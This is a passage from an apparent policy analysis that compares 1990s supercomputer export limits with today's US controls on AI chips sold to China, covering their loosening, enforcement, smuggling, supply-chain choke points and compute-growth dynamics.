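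| Nvidia B300 | Well above 21,000 | Only with a licence that officials presume they will refuse |

### Lewis's case against performance limits

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for CEPA, a think tank, argues that the MTOPS limits are a warning about chip controls. He says that buyers could combine uncontrolled chips to get around the limits, that officials had to keep raising the limits because chips kept improving, and that the restrictions gave China another reason to build its own industry. He expects chip controls to leave China with stronger chip and AI industries.

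The record only partly supports the first point. Los Alamos built the Avalon cluster in four days in 1998, and by 2001 GAO thought clusters had made the controls ineffective. But for years clusters performed poorly on problems that required frequent communication between processors, and nobody showed that a foreign weapons laboratory had used one in place of an American supercomputer. Today's rules also address the combining of chips more directly, by considering performance density and the total computing power of linked data centres. These measures may not prevent it, but officials in the 1990s had nothing comparable.

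Lewis's second point is the best supported. The computer threshold for countries such as China doubled about every 13 months from 1991 to 2002. The chip limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022, but the level at which officials will consider a sale to China rose from 4,800 to 21,000 in 39 months, doubling about every 18 months. The comparison is rough because a chip below 21,000 still needs a licence, while a computer below the old limits often did not.

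The reasons for the increases differed, however. In the 1990s officials said that they could no longer control the computers they were releasing. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that it wanted to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and it did not claim that Chinese buyers could get H200s anyway. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to EconoTimes. If the government had wanted to keep the old level in 2026, it could probably have done so for longer than it could in the 1990s.

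The third point is harder to judge from the MTOPS period, because China could then buy plenty of American computers. The US government approved 1,924 for China in less than two years from November 1997. China had also been funding its own high technology since 1986. The later bans did push particular projects, such as Tianhe-2, towards Chinese chips. But Beijing responded to an offer of H200s by restricting imports, which suggests that denial was not the main reason for China's efforts. Lewis could reply that China had learned from years of American controls not to rely on such offers.

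Lewis thinks American restrictions also helped foreign competitors in other fields, including satellites, encryption and drones. He admits that controls on the design of military jet engine parts had some success, because they protected the knowledge needed to make the parts as well as the parts themselves. That exception supports the case for the controls on chipmaking equipment that the United States introduced alongside the chip limits.

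### What CoCom suggests about delay and enforcement

Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws three lessons from CoCom, the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. Controls that begin with a few technologies tend to expand, which makes them harder to enforce. The target country still gets much of the technology through smuggling, spying and third countries. And allies quarrel over the costs, even when they fear the same enemy. Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China, because China trades much more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did and worries them less.

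Chip controls have already had some of these problems. They covered China in 2022, dozens of countries in 2023 and, on paper, the whole world in January 2025. Protests from partners helped end the diffusion framework, which fits the third lesson. But the government has also loosened controls. It abandoned the framework and reopened sales of the H200, and in the 1990s it repeatedly relaxed the supercomputer limits. Strong American companies that want to export can counter the tendency to add more controls.

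CoCom is also a broader precedent than the supercomputer rules because it covered machine tools, telephone equipment and much else, so the leaks in its controls do not show how well a government can guard a few products. The 1980s arrangement with Japan covered about ten supercomputer models, and Goodman and colleagues knew of few successful covert acquisitions of Western supercomputers during the Cold War.

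Defenders of the chip controls do not need to show that the controls can stop China completely. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and over time degrade their military abilities. Lind and Mastanduno report some evidence of delay under CoCom. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet military catch up in integrated circuits faster than expected. The economist Philip Hanson thought the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military development to an important degree.

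Critics can cite that CIA finding as evidence that embargoes leak, and defenders can cite it as evidence that the lead would have lasted longer with better enforcement. The defenders' argument is more convincing where enforcement can practically be improved. Location checks on chips, stricter rules for resellers and more inspections at short notice would all fix weaknesses that existed in the 1990s, but they would also cost money and give foreign buyers more reasons to look elsewhere.

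Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on another explanation for the Soviet lag, that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. China's companies can, so a smuggled chip is likely to be worth more to China than a smuggled computer was to the Soviet Union. For the same reason, the lead of several years under CoCom is not good evidence that similar controls would produce the same lead over China.

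### A fixed need and a growing one

The amount of computing needed for a given weapons calculation stays the same as computers get faster, so a country held back by export controls will eventually reach it. For example, suppose designers need one million MTOPS and have a fifth of that, and the computers they can get double in speed every 18 months. They will have enough in about three and a half years, after which denying them faster machines will do little to hinder that project.

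Developers of the most advanced AI models, by contrast, have used several times as much computing for each generation as for the last. If the need grows fourfold every year and a country has a fifth as much computing as the leader, it will reach each level about 14 months later for as long as the growth and the shortage last. This favours chip controls, because denial can preserve a lead instead of only postponing one result.

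The case for controls on AI chips is weaker if their purpose is to keep China from gaining a particular ability. Once someone has built an AI system that can do a certain task, better methods usually let others match it with less computing, so the controls can only delay China. The value of that delay depends on what the United States does with it, and on whether a year's advantage in AI matters more than a year's advantage in weapons simulation. For an established nuclear power with a stock of tested warheads, a year without a faster computer probably mattered very little.

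The need for computing could also stop growing. If further increases brought little improvement, a country with a fifth as much computing would catch up, as in the weapons case.

### Test data and training data

Computers were a less important target for export controls because weapons laboratories also need nuclear test data, which is scarce. Denying computers to a country that had never tested a weapon achieved little, and even China, which had tested, may have lacked data more than computing speed.

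AI developers have no equally scarce ingredient. They train models largely on text, images and computer code, much of which a Chinese company can collect as easily as an American one. Skilled staff matter a great deal, but China has many. Chips are therefore closer to being the input that limits progress. Reinsch called such an input a choke point, and denied that computers were one for military production. By this reasoning, a shortage of chips should harm an AI programme more than a shortage of computers harmed a nuclear one.

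Each failure of the controls also does more harm with AI chips, because AI developers don't depend on scarce data. A country that had never tested a nuclear weapon was limited in what it could do with American computers because it lacked test data, whereas an AI company can put smuggled chips to full use immediately. A finished AI model is also a file that someone can copy or publish, and whoever receives it benefits from the computing that went into it. A stolen weapons simulation program is much less useful without the knowledge and test results behind it.

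### Few makers and millions of chips

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia and AMD design the main American chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's H200, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. In 2022 the United States also restricted chipmaking equipment to make it harder for China to replace the chips it could not buy. The MTOPS limits had no such support. India built its supercomputers from British and American processors, and by 2000 American companies could send China fast processors without a licence.

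This counts clearly in favour of chip controls, at least for some years. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and with low yields of usable chips, but they also point out that Huawei recovered from restrictions many observers had expected to destroy it. LineShine shows that China can obtain a large number of fast processors of its own design, though outsiders don't know who manufactures them. Its 45,360 processors are about a twentieth of the number of chips the United States approved for China in six months, so a country can have the fastest supercomputer in the world and still be short of chips for AI.

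Supercomputers also came from very few makers in the 1980s, and the controls seem to have worked best then. They weakened when mass-market processors became good enough to replace specialized ones. Controls on AI chips could weaken in the same way if Chinese factories learned to make adequate chips in large numbers, or if developers learned to train models well on ordinary hardware. The controls also depend on continued cooperation from the allies that make the equipment, and Lind and Mastanduno expect the most trouble there.

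AI chips are much harder to track than supercomputers because there are so many more of them. Goodman and colleagues thought that individual computers became difficult to track once there were somewhere between 200 and several thousand. American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers in 21 months of the 1990s, but applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China alone in about six months. No system of visits could check that many chips, and an H200 chip is also far easier to hide than a Cray supercomputer.

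How much diversion matters depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Suppose one percent of the 879,000 approved chips, or about 8,800, ended up with the wrong users, and all of those were H200s. That would be a modest number for training a leading AI model, since the company xAI was already using 100,000 H100s in one cluster in 2024, but a large number for a nuclear weapons laboratory. At 34 teraflops each, the chips would have a combined 64-bit speed of about 300 petaflops, more than twice that of TaihuLight and some 300,000 times the Cox Committee's figure.

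A small amount of smuggling could therefore defeat controls on weapons simulation but matter little to controls on AI. China's weapons academy needed only small orders from ordinary resellers to get chips with a useful amount of 64-bit computing. An AI developer that relied on smuggling would need perhaps a thousand times as many chips, which should be easier to notice. But by one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is anywhere near correct, even smuggling on that scale can get past the present controls.
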